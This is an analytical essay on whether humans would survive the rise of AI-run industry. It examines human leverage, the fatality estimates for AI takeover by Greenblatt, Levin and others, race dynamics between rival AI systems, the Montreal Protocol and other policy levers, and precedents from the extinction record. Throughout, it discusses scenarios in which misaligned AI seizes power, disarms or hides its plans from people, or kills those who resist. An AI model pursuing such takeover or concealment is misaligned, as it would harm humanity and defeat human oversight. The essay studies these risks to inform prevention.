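The essay's strongest point is that AI systems depend on people, but that dependence has weakened, fastest of all in software. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, though engineers still had to approve it. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes 90 per cent of the company's code. Use elsewhere seems lower. In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, respondents estimated that AI had generated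 or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025.

AI can write most of the code for a research project without doing most of the research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, examines how other tasks can limit the benefit of faster coding. If a project takes ten hours and half of that is coding, making the coding instant still leaves five hours of work. Research therefore goes at most twice as fast until AI takes over some of the other work, such as choosing experiments. AI is beginning to do so. Europa Press reported on 3 November 2026 that Anthropic was close to its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones.

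Physical work depends on people much more. At its iron mines in Western Australia, Rio Tinto uses driverless trucks and trains that staff supervise from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, but mechanics still have to repair them. Other mines are hardly automated. A 2017 report by the Intergovernmental Forum on Mining estimated that 40 million people mined on a small scale, often with hand tools, compared with 7 million in industrial mining. The small-scale miners produced about a quarter of the world's tin and tantalum, metals that electronics manufacturers use in solder and capacitors.

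In a modern chip factory, overhead robots carry silicon wafers between machines, and people rarely touch the wafers. But engineers still have to install and repair the machines. In 2023 TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, postponed production at its first factory in Arizona by a year because it had too few skilled workers to install the equipment.

Building a data centre takes many more people than running one. Meta said its Louisiana data centre would need about 5,000 workers at the peak of construction and about 500 once it was running. Power grids run mostly automatically until something breaks, and then people have to fix them. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, American utilities sent about 50,000 workers to restore electricity. Microsoft's sealed data centre on the seabed ran for two years without anyone touching it, but it drew its power from the grid on shore.

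If everyone stopped working for AI systems today, the systems would run out of electricity long before they ran out of working chips. Richards and colleagues are still right that AI cannot maintain itself, but most people would lose their leverage well before AI could. If the AI industry needed only a million technicians, their employers could pay them well and ignore everyone else.

People are also coming to depend on AI, which makes the checkpoints harder to use. A country whose hospitals, banks and food deliveries relied on AI could not switch it off without hurting its own population. Each step towards automation also saves some company money, so competitors would have to agree to stop at a checkpoint.

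AI systems that still need humans won't necessarily benefit them. Humans know that they depend on other species, yet they poisoned India's vultures and still clear forests, because whoever does the damage bears only a small part of the loss. For the same reason, competing AI systems could neglect the humans they all need.

A useful partner can become unnecessary. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules around 1918, when the animals pulled ploughs and wagons. By 1960, after tractors and trucks had replaced them, only about 3 million were left. The number fell mostly because owners bred fewer animals, and horses survived mainly because people enjoy riding them. Unlike horses, humans own property and control their own reproduction, but their usefulness would not protect them once machines did the work more cheaply.

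### Would AI systems trade with humans?

Humans don't trade with ants, and people who doubt that AI would trade with humans often cite this. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that the reason is that ants can't understand an offer, not that they are weak. Ants could clean pipes, find leaks and chase pests off crops. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which might cost $3, and that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5, compared with around $35 an hour for a human cleaner. AI systems can talk to humans, so the main obstacle to trade with ants would not apply.

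Grace adds that even someone without useful skills has something to offer, because they can agree to get out of the way. An AI-run company that wanted a valley could pay its farmers to leave instead of fighting them. But the farmers would need somewhere to go, and such offers would become harder to accept as companies filled the remaining land.

The economic theory of comparative advantage gives another reason to expect trade. Suppose that in an hour a robot can make 20 machine parts or tend 10 gardens, while a person can make 1 part or tend 2 gardens. The robot is better at both, but it gives up two parts for every garden it tends, while the person gives up only half a part. Both gain if the person does the gardening and the robot gives the person between half a part and two parts for each garden.

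The person's pay depends on how scarce robots are. If a garden owner can run another robot for 20 cents an hour and it tends ten gardens in that time, each garden costs 2 cents, so a person who tends two an hour can earn at most 4 cents an hour. At that rate, the person would have to work 75 hours a day to earn $3 a day, the World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty. Econlib, an economics website, likewise cautions that comparative advantage implies gains for both sides but doesn't determine how those gains are divided.

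Hiring people may not be worth even 4 cents, because they make mistakes, need supervision and would hold up machines that work much faster. Duvenaud compares it to employing 12-year-olds for a dollar an hour, which most businesses wouldn't want to do even if it were legal.

The theory also compares trade with leaving each other alone, not with robbery. For two centuries, Europeans in North America traded metal tools, cloth and guns for Native Americans' furs. Both sides wanted the trade and could communicate well enough, yet settlers later took most of the land because they valued it more than the furs. Grace's argument therefore gives good reason to expect AI systems to trade with humans while human work is worth something to them. After that, people would depend on their property rights and on whoever enforced them.

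### Would people fight back?

People who could no longer strike, vote or sell their work might still fight. In response to Ryan Greenblatt's notes on how many people an AI takeover might kill, John Clark Levin argues that explosive industrial growth is unlikely to kill people who just stand by. For that to happen, humans would have to lose all power almost instantly, and the AI would have to care about them to an oddly precise degree, enough to disempower them without killing them but too little to mind when its industry killed billions. If people saw the oceans about to boil, they would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI in time, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

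Levin also expects few outcomes between almost everyone surviving and almost everyone dying. Hospitals limit deaths in a pandemic and armies protect civilians in a war, but deaths can rise very quickly once the hospitals are overwhelmed or the army loses. About half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the people on board. This comparison is not very strong, because other disasters do kill an intermediate share, such as the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's people.

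Still, the claim that humans could die like birds on a drained marsh leaves out that humans, unlike birds, can work out who is harming them and fight back. An AI system that started out indifferent to people would have a reason to attack them once they damaged its power lines. Deaths from that attack would be deliberate, even though the conflict had begun with a side effect.

Something like this happened in Nigeria. Oil spills ruined farmland and fishing grounds in the Niger Delta, and in 1993 mass protests by the Ogoni people led Shell to stop production on their land. The military government, which got most of its revenue from oil, hanged the protest leader Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others in 1995. Armed groups elsewhere in the delta later attacked pipelines and cut the country's oil output by a quarter or more. In 2009 the government offered the fighters an amnesty and monthly payments.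 Nobody spilled the oil to hurt the Ogoni, but the damage led to protests and then executions, and the government started paying the fighters once they could impose serious losses.

AI-run industry would have pipelines, cables and power stations that people could attack, which would give people some leverage even if nobody needed their labour. The risk of attack would also give the industry's owners a reason to disarm people early, or to hide plans that might alarm them. If several AI systems were competing, people might find an ally among them, but only for as long as the ally had a use for them.

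People are less certain to resist if the harm comes slowly, through rising prices or an unnoticed poison. Even obvious harm doesn't always provoke resistance. Amartya Sen wrote that in the Bengal famine of 1943, people starved in front of well-stocked shops that the state protected. Many were already weak, and they had no weapons or organisation. If Levin means that large numbers of people would never die passively, the claim goes too far, but it is much harder to believe that everyone would. The famine killed about one in twenty or thirty of Bengal's people and left the police and the army well fed. An expansion that threatened all humans would also threaten people who had weapons and people who knew how the machines worked.

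## What sparing humans would cost, and who would pay

People would have less reason to fight if AI systems left them enough to live on. Some researchers think this would take so little of a powerful AI's resources that even slight concern for humans would save them, while others think slight concern would do no good. Most of this debate is about a single AI or several acting together, but giving up the same small share of resources could be much harder for AI systems that compete with each other.

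### Would slight concern be enough?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argues that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them even though space contains far more energy than the Earth. The AI could use both the Sun and the Earth's plants and animals, as long as the plants and animals yielded more energy than it took to harvest them. People who had built one superintelligence could build a rival to it, so the first one would be safer without them. Soares thinks making an AI care about humans even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

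Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) estimates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 × 10^-10 of its energy by leaving a gap to light the Earth. The same share of a $170 billion fortune is $77, and a billionaire doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. The small size of the loss would therefore matter only if the AI wanted people to survive.

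Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, agreed that an AI that developed industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. But he guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by "more like a month than a year", and that killing humans would gain it only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. The AI would lose little from a month's delay because most of what it could eventually use is in other galaxies, and very few of them drift out of reach in a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and humanity would readily spend more than that on protecting nature or on honouring gods that hardly anyone believes in. If an AI's preferences were as messy as people's, it could easily care that much about the civilisation that built it.

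Yudkowsky and Soares answer this at more length in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI's other preferences would distort any slight concern it had for humans. People who want to preserve nature might remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to alter them. It could also grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. This is a good argument against expecting a happy future but a weaker one for expecting extinction, because people survive in several of these examples, though without control over their lives.

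Ryan Greenblatt turned these considerations into rough probabilities in 2025. The estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* apply only if misaligned AI has already seized practically all power. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. There is a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient or failed to act on such a minor priority. The chance that a small motive exists and works is therefore

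0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7

Greenblatt then allows for a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. An AI might also kill people while taking power, or because it wanted them dead. With these dangers included, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die on average and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent.

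The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent. Greenblatt attributes more of it to possible deals than to the AI's kindness, including deals with alien civilisations that might compensate the AI for sparing humans. One reader found the reasoning sensible but gave the AI only a 10 to 15 per cent chance of caring even a little. Replacing 85 per cent with 15 lowers the chance that a small motive exists and works from about 70 per cent to 12.

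An AI that cares slightly about humans might not give up even a tiny share of its resources to spare them. Another reader pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still prefer an extra galaxy to either. Greenblatt replied that people's concern for others often doesn't work like this. Few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, however much they could do with it.

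John Clark Levin, who expects people to fight back, gives more extreme estimates. Levin sees a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 per cent of people and a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or keeps only a few alive, as if in a zoo, which leaves 8 per cent for everything in between. These figures include futures without a takeover. If AI does take over, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent. Levin also doubts that an AI would calmly weigh human lives against distant galaxies, because AI systems that defy people today have usually become confused or slipped into a malicious persona.

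None of these numbers comes from data. They also describe a seizure of power, whereas the production web gains power mostly through trade. The numbers are less useful than the point both sides agree on, which is that an AI without rivals would give up very little by sparing humans. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what goals it would have.

### What a month's delay costs a rival

Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Expanding a few days more slowly makes almost no long-run difference to society as a whole, but a system that finishes a few days before its rivals can take a much larger share. Greenblatt likewise makes an exception for AIs that compete in an industrial race and can't coordinate. Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because one AI would probably gain a decisive lead too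 quickly.

The cost of waiting depends on how fast industry grows. If two systems start out equal and one of them pauses, its size compared with its rival's is

2^(−delay / doubling time)

| Time for industry to double | Gap after a one-month delay | Gap after a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3% smaller | 29% smaller |
| 1 year | 6% smaller | 50% smaller |
| 3 months | 21% smaller | 94% smaller |
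| 1 month | 50% smaller | more than 99.9% smaller |

Suppose that industry doubles every year and that the two systems eventually divide everything within reach in proportion to their size. If only one of them waits a month, its share falls from 50 per cent to 48.6. That loss, 1.4 per cent of everything, is more than ten million times the billionth that an AI without rivals would lose by waiting. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for humans would accept the smaller loss but not the larger one. But if both systems wait, each keeps its half and loses only the billionth.

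A gap of 6 per cent would rarely decide a war. But it could grow if protecting people required more than one pause. A system that fell a month behind every year for ten years would end up 44 per cent smaller than its rival. The bottom row of the table is probably too pessimistic, because the delay would be shorter if industry grew that fast. Christiano thought it might be hours or days. If industry doubled every month and the delay was one day, the careful system would be only about 2 per cent smaller.

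Waiting might also achieve nothing if only one system does it. If one system pauses to keep the climate livable while the other goes on heating it, people still lose their habitat, only slightly later, and the first system's sacrifice has achieved very little. Even a system that cares about humans therefore has a reason not to go first.

### What people pay to spare other species

Humans are the only dominant species whose spending on nature we can examine. The UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) estimates that governments and businesses spent $220 billion on protecting, restoring and sustainably managing nature in 2023, about 0.2 per cent of the world's economic output. They would need to spend $571 billion a year by 2030 to meet global goals, or about 0.5 per cent of output, so the 2023 total was roughly two-fifths of what is needed.

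In the same year, $7.3 trillion went to activities that harm nature, including fossil fuel subsidies and investment in energy and utilities. UNEP describes this as $30 spent destroying nature for every dollar spent protecting it. Nearly all of that money was spent to get fuel, power and other useful things, and the damage was a side effect.

In 2022 governments agreed to conserve 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030, raise $200 billion a year for nature and cut harmful subsidies by at least $500 billion a year. *COP17* (Dwyer, 2026) reported that by October 2026 they were falling short on 22 of the agreement's 23 targets. At the talks in Armenia that month, organisers counted about $1.8 billion in new finance (AsiaOne, *Countries reach COP17 deal to speed up biodiversity action*, 2026), less than 1 per cent of the $200 billion annual goal.

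Much of the argument in Armenia was about who should pay. Rich countries had missed their own target of $20 billion a year by 2025, and some large economies wanted to add other countries to the list of donors. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) also reports that a fund set up two years earlier was nearly empty. Companies that profit from the genetic data of wild species are supposed to pay into it, but payment is voluntary, so a drug company that contributes has less to spend on research than a competitor that doesn't. Governments behave similarly. Many have set targets for rewarding good practice, but the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026) notes that far fewer have committed to cutting harmful subsidies, a step that would hurt industries at home.

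The money does help where people spend it. Langhammer, Bull and colleagues (2024), in *The Positive Impact of Conservation Action*, combined 186 studies that compared places or populations under conservation with similar ones without it. The studies contained 665 trials, each tracking one measure of nature, such as the abundance of a species. The results were as follows:

| Outcome compared with doing nothing | Share of trials |
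|---|---|
| Nature improved because of the action | 45.4% |
| Nature declined, but more slowly | 20.6% |
| Nature improved, but less than without the action | 11.6% |
| Nature declined more than without the action | 20.6% |
| No difference | 1.8% |

Conservation helped in two-thirds of the trials. Removing invasive species had the largest average effect, while protected areas had a smaller but clearly positive one. Some efforts backfired, as in India, where workers who pulled out an invasive alga helped it spread. Protected areas could do worse than unprotected land if nobody enforced the rules, because people moved in to hunt, farm or gather. Half of the studies came from western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, so the results may be less reliable for poorer countries. But there are good results from poorer countries too. In logging areas in the Congo Basin, deforestation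 was 74 per cent lower if the company had a management plan (University of Oxford, 2024).

This record gives some support to both sides of the debate about slight concern. People pay far more than a billionth of their income to spare other species, even though most of them will never see a vaquita or a Congo forest. Sparing nature would also take a share of their income about five million times as large as the share Greenblatt's AI would give up to spare humans, so their failure to pay in full doesn't show that an AI would refuse to give up so much less. But people also neglect cheap priorities. Mexico could compensate every gillnet fisher in the vaquita's range for a tiny fraction of its national income. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* concedes that human organisations almost never do a good job of very small, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work, though AIs might be better at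 it.

The most worrying part of the human record is how rivals decide who pays. Rivals that could easily afford the total cost together have spent years arguing about how to divide it while the damage continued.

### How governments got rivals to stop making CFCs

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows how rivals can be made to share a cost. In the 1980s the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had resisted regulation for years, and American producers particularly feared a rule that applied only to them, because foreign producers would take their customers. In 1986 DuPont publicly backed international limits, which would bind its competitors too. It was also well placed to sell substitutes.

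The treaty first required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments later tightened this to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Each government enforced the limits on its own companies. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no country had to worry about limiting CFCs almost alone.

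Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and to restrict imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that refused to join would therefore have lost customers instead of gaining them. China and India held out at first because substitutes were expensive. In 1990 the rich countries created a fund to pay for the switch, and both joined soon afterwards. Every country is now a member.

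Cheating still happened. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace roughly half the increase to eastern China, where some factories were probably using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again within about two years.

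The treaty set a limit for everyone, penalized countries that stayed out, helped those that could least afford to join, and used measurements that no member could block. Rules for AI-run industry could use the same methods. For example, countries could refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to any state that allowed unlimited expansion. That threat would be powerful as long as a few companies made nearly all advanced chips, but it would not work against an AI-run state with its own chip factories.

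The Montreal Protocol addressed an easier problem, however. American officials estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that, by the same estimates, the United States would have gained well over $1 trillion even if it had acted alone. Governments that gave up CFCs were protecting their own people. AI systems would not have this incentive to give up growth to keep the air breathable, unless they cared about humans or humans could penalize them for the damage.

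### Charges and caps

A charge on damage makes every rival pay for the harm it does. In the contest model, a tax of 1 on each unit of effort halved the damage without changing anyone's share. To enforce the charge, a tax authority needs to see what companies do and be able to seize money or property if they don't pay. If one country refuses to impose the charge, its companies can undercut everyone else's. The European Union partly addresses this with a carbon charge on steel, cement and some other goods imported since January 2026, which reduces what foreign producers gain from weaker rules at home. But the charge affects only what they sell to the EU, so an AI-run economy that traded mostly with itself could ignore it.

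A charge also lets anyone who can afford it go on doing damage. Suppose a regulator sets a charge on waste heat that it expects to limit the world's energy use to a hundred times the present level, which would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C. If energy turns out to be more valuable to machines than expected, and its use reaches four hundred times the present level, the warming rises to about 11°C. With a cap at a hundred times the present level, the same mistake would raise the price of energy but cause no extra warming. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that, when a regulator is unsure of the costs, limits work better than charges if damage rises steeply, as it does with heat.

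Caps can work very well within one country. Since 1995, American power plants have needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they release. Instruments in the chimneys measure the gas continuously, and a company that exceeds its permits pays a fine for every extra ton and loses permits for the following year. Emissions fell from nearly 16 million tons in 1990 to under 1 million in 2021, although cheap natural gas and other rules also contributed.

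A cap on heat would have to cover the whole world, and as with fishing quotas, it would help only if the total was low enough. Cheating would be hard to hide, because satellites can detect large sources of heat, but stopping a state that openly refused the cap would be much harder. Other states could cut off its supplies or attack its power plants, but they would have to do so before it became too powerful to stop.

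### Reserved land and energy

Governments could also set aside enough land, water and energy for people and let machines compete for the rest. Energy would be the easiest of these to set aside. If the economy had a hundred times today's energy supply, everything humanity uses now would be 1 per cent of the total. Food takes much less energy. Yudkowsky calculates that all human bodies together run on about 800 billion watts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

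Land is harder to spare because its total doesn't grow. A reserve covering a third of the world's land would still take up that third when the machine economy was a thousand times larger, and the land's value to that economy would keep rising. The reserve would also share its atmosphere with the rest of the world, so the people inside would still need a cap on heat and pollution outside.

A reserve's main weakness is that its enforcer may want what is in it. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for the Sioux. Only the United States had the power to keep settlers out. An army expedition confirmed in 1874 that there was gold in the hills, many prospectors moved in, and in 1877 Congress took the land. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of about $106 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back.

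Reserves for people would be safer if people could defend them, or if several rivals guaranteed them and each lost something when another broke in. A single rival that ignored the boundary might start a rush, as the prospectors did, because the others would expect to lose their share of the land if they stayed out.

### Who loses power first in a shortage

Some rules of this kind already exist for electricity. In February 2021 a winter storm caused long blackouts in Texas. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. In June 2025, with data centres asking for huge new connections, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which mainly concerns customers that use 75 megawatts or more. If they connect after 2025, the local utility must be able to cut them off when the grid operator orders blackouts, so that homes can stay connected for longer. The operator can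 also tell many large users to switch to their backup generators before a shortage gets that bad. Some critical industries are exempt.

The law is easy to enforce because the utility controls the switch. A data-centre company that refuses the condition can't get a connection, and all of its competitors in Texas face the same condition. But the company can build in another state, or build its own gas plant and stay off the grid. That plant would draw on the same gas supply as everyone else's, and gas shortages were a major cause of the 2021 blackouts. The law gives households priority only during emergencies, which last hours or days. It doesn't address prices, and rising demand could make power unaffordable for years.

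Still, Senate Bill 6 is a useful model because it sets out in advance who must give up power in a shortage. Governments could write similar rules for water in a drought or grain in a bad harvest. They would have to keep the physical means of enforcement under human control, since a switch operated by an AI system would protect people only if that system used it.

### Agreements between AI systems

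If humans could no longer enforce any rules, their safety would depend on agreements between AI systems. With such agreements, sparing humans would again require little sacrifice. If all systems paused together, none would fall behind, and each would lose less than a billionth of what it could eventually have. A system that cared slightly about humans and was strong enough to disrupt the others' plans could insist on protection for the Earth, and the others would have little reason to refuse.

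AI systems might be better than governments at making promises they can't break. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way to get cooperation in a game where each player does best by cheating. Each player submits a program to play for it, and the programs can read each other's code. A program can follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise cheat". When two copies of it meet, both cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Two AI systems could in principle agree to a pause in the same way. In practice, each would have to know that the code it had read was the code running the other's factories, and that the other had no factories elsewhere. Nobody today can reliably predict a large AI model's behavior by inspecting its weights.

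An agreement must also last. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) makes optimistic assumptions, including fairly kind AI systems and an early agreement to protect the Earth, but still predicts that most biological humans will die out within 10 to 80 years, and calls 80 unrealistically long. It argues that once the systems have used up the rest of the solar system, the lineages that grab the most resources will dominate, and their descendants may no longer care about the agreement. The essay accepts that AI systems could foresee and prevent this, but only while those that care are still strong enough to bind the rest. Even a year's delay could be too long, because for faster-thinking systems it might be like hundreds or thousands of years, enough time for several generations to evolve. The argument for acting early is persuasive, but the timeline is less so,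 because nobody knows how quickly such systems would change or whether they would let their successors change at all.

Humans would not be a party to the agreement, so the systems that made it could amend it without asking them. The danger is smaller if at least one powerful system has some concern for humans, because the others would gain almost nothing by overruling it. If none of the systems cares about humans, their only protection is whatever they can still offer or threaten.

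A system that never joined the agreement would be the greater danger. Suppose the members control 99 per cent of industry and double their output every year, while an outsider controls the other 1 per cent and doubles its output every six months. The outsider catches up in about 6.6 years. If the members stop growing altogether and the outsider doubles its output every month, it catches up in about 6.6 months. Limits on copying AI systems could slow the outsider, but only if someone could impose them on it.

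The members would therefore need to notice the outsider and stop it while it was still small enough to stop easily. But each might wait for another member to act, as countries do when a neighbour breaks a treaty. By the time the outsider was their equal, stopping it would probably take a war, which could harm people more than the expansion the members had agreed to prevent.

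## How well the extinction record predicts the human case

If agreements and rules both failed, humans would be in roughly the position of a species whose habitat someone else is taking over. Some such species have died out, but many more have survived. The extinction record is therefore a warning for humans only if they resemble the species that died out more than those that survived.

### Which species die out

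In 2000, Andy Purvis and colleagues compared threatened and safe species of primates and carnivores. Species were at greater risk if they had a small range, lived at low density, bred slowly or fed high in the food chain. Together these traits accounted for nearly half of the variation in risk, and much of the rest depended on what people were doing nearby.

Filipe Chichorro and colleagues combined results from many kinds of organism in 2019 and found that a small range and a narrow choice of habitats raised extinction risk whatever the organism, while body size had no consistent effect. Among mammals, however, Marcel Cardillo and colleagues found in 2005 that the risk rises sharply once a species weighs more than about 3 kilograms.

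Species on islands often lack defences against newcomers. Richard Duncan and colleagues estimated in 2013 that about two-thirds of the bird populations they studied on remote Pacific islands died out between the first human settlement and the arrival of Europeans. Flightless species were more than 30 times as likely to die out as those that could fly.

Humans have some of these traits but not others:

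| Trait | Effect on other species | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Small range | Raises the risk in most groups | Live permanently on every continent except Antarctica |
| Few habitats | Raises the risk in most groups | Live in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic |
| Specialised diet | Raises the risk in some groups, such as insect-eating bats | Can eat almost anything, but get about two-fifths of their calories from rice, wheat and maize |
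| Large body | Raises the risk among mammals | Adults weigh around 60 kilograms |
| Slow breeding | Raises the risk, especially if adults are killed | World population has never grown much faster than 2 per cent a year |
| Island life | Raises the risk, especially for flightless birds | About nine in ten live on continents |

Humans' wide geographic range helps protect them from extinction, although their biology makes them vulnerable. Range is the better predictor of extinction risk, so a biologist who knew only these traits would probably rank humans among the least threatened large mammals.

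A wide range protects a species less when the damage is worldwide. In 2007, Jonathan Payne and Seth Finnegan examined marine fossils spanning about 500 million years and found that widespread groups usually survived better than local ones, but that this advantage shrank during mass extinctions. Humans' wide range would help them much less if AI-run industry overheated the whole planet than if it took over one region after another.

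A species can also be vulnerable despite its large numbers. In 1875 a swarm of Rocky Mountain locusts, probably trillions of them, crossed the American plains. The last known living specimens were found in 1902. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood has argued that between outbreaks the species survived only in certain river valleys, where settlers destroyed its eggs by ploughing, irrigating and grazing cattle. Farmers would have welcomed the locust's extinction, but if Lockwood is right, they caused it unintentionally.

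Humans have no single breeding ground to lose, but about half of them eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser, which comes from a fairly small number of factories. Losing those factories could kill billions of people, though not those who farm without synthetic fertiliser.

### When humans reached new continents

The closest precedent for the arrival of a new dominant species is the spread of humans out of Africa. Anthony Barnosky estimated in 2008 that half of all mammal species weighing more than 44 kilograms died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. The losses varied greatly between continents. In 2004 Barnosky and colleagues gave these figures for genera of large mammals:

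| Continent | Share of large-mammal genera lost |
|---|---|
| Africa | 18% |
| Eurasia | 36% |
| North America | 72% |
| South America | 83% |
| Australia | 88% |

Africa's animals had lived with humans and their ancestors for millions of years, and Eurasia's for more than a million, while those of Australia and the Americas had never met a human. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, an online essay, argues that Africa's lighter losses offer hope because they suggest that species that evolve together are more likely to survive together. But African animals had millions of years to adapt to hunters whose weapons improved slowly, whereas humans would have to adapt to AI within decades, through laws and habits instead of evolution.

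Slow breeding seems to have mattered more than size. In 2002, Christopher Johnson compared extinct mammals with survivors and found that slow breeders were at high risk whatever they weighed. The slow breeders that survived mostly lived in forests, and many lived in trees or came out at night, so they met people less often.

Small bands of hunters could wipe out a species without trying. If a herd can grow by 5 per cent a year and hunters kill 6 per cent, it shrinks by about 1 per cent a year. A hunter would see it fall by a third in forty years, which might look like bad luck. After 700 years, a population of a million would be down to about 900. At the same rate, eight billion humans would take about 1,600 years to fall to a thousand, so their numbers would give them a long time to respond.

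These extinctions are good evidence of how much a new dominant species can change, but weaker evidence about side effects, because people hunted many of the animals for meat. The clearest side effect was the loss of predators such as sabre-toothed cats, which probably starved as their prey disappeared.

### The dispute over climate

The climate changed at the end of the last ice age, at about the time many of these animals died out, so scientists disagree about how much humans contributed. In 2014, Christopher Sandom and colleagues mapped the losses country by country and found that the severity of extinction closely followed the history of human settlement. They found at most a weak link to climate, and only in Eurasia.

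Ground sloths help test whether climate or people caused the extinctions. They disappeared from the American mainland around 11,000 years ago but survived on Caribbean islands for several thousand years longer, until after people arrived there. If a changing climate had killed the sloths, the island sloths should have died out at about the same time. Large mammals had also survived many earlier swings between cold and warm periods.

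But in North America, Mathew Stewart and colleagues reported in 2021 that large mammals declined when the climate turned cold about 13,000 years ago, and found no link to human population growth. They estimated population sizes from the number of dated bones and archaeological remains, which is a rough method. In Australia, Stephen Wroe and colleagues argued in 2013 that only a small minority of the lost species are known to have survived until humans arrived.

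The evidence that humans caused the extinctions is strongest on islands and fairly strong worldwide, though climate change probably made the extinctions worse in the north. This combination of causes offers little reassurance, because humans would also face competition from AI while the climate was changing.

### Other kinds of human

The extinction record includes other humans as well as animals very different from people, such as woolly mammoths and giant kangaroos. About 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with at least four other kinds of human that have since died out: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and two small-bodied species on islands in Indonesia and the Philippines. They made tools and ate much the same food as *Homo sapiens*.

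Nobody knows what killed most of the other human species. The best evidence is for the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago. In a 2020 computer model by the climate scientist Axel Timmermann, they died out at about the right time only if *Homo sapiens* was much better at exploiting the same food. But Krist Vaesen and colleagues calculated in 2019 that inbreeding and chance could have been enough to wipe them out, because there were so few of them. Pasquale Raia and colleagues found in 2020 that Neanderthals had lost much of the area whose climate suited them before they died out, and thought competition had probably made things worse. Neanderthals also had children with *Homo sapiens*, and most people outside Africa get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

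Human societies that met stronger ones are an even closer comparison, because both sides could plan, negotiate and understand what was happening. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the population of the Americas fell by about 90 per cent in the century after 1492, from roughly 60 million to 6 million. Most of the deaths came from diseases that Europeans brought unintentionally, though war, forced labour and hunger also killed many people. Some peoples disappeared, but many others lost nearly all their land and survived, and their descendants now number in the tens of millions. This is a worrying precedent for mass death and disempowerment, but a weaker one for extinction, because many peoples survived even though the settlers had a use for almost all the land that the survivors needed.

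### Species that live well beside people

Humans have little effect on many species. In 2019 Maria Dornelas and colleagues examined thousands of populations that biologists had counted repeatedly. About 85 per cent showed no clear trend, 8 per cent were growing and 7 per cent were shrinking. These surveys leave out many of the places that people have already completely cleared, so they probably understate the harm.

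A few species have done extremely well. Brown rats, originally from northern China and Mongolia, have followed people to every continent except Antarctica. Pigeons, whose ancestors nested on cliffs, now nest on buildings. There are hundreds of millions of dogs but only a few hundred thousand wolves. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in 1627, but there are now about 1.5 billion cattle.

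By biologists' usual measures, cattle and chickens are among the most successful animals on Earth. Farmers slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them at about six weeks old. Breeders have also made the birds much heavier. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues found in 2014 that a modern meat chicken weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a breed from 1957. A human population that AI systems bred for their own purposes could likewise grow very large in number and have no say in how breeding changed it.

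Pets live more comfortably than wild rats, but their owners decide where they live and whether they breed. Rats decide both for themselves, so in one way they are freer, but they have no influence over the poison and rubbish collection that determine how many of them survive. The Canadian province of Alberta has kept itself almost free of rats since the 1950s by patrolling its border and killing any colony it finds.

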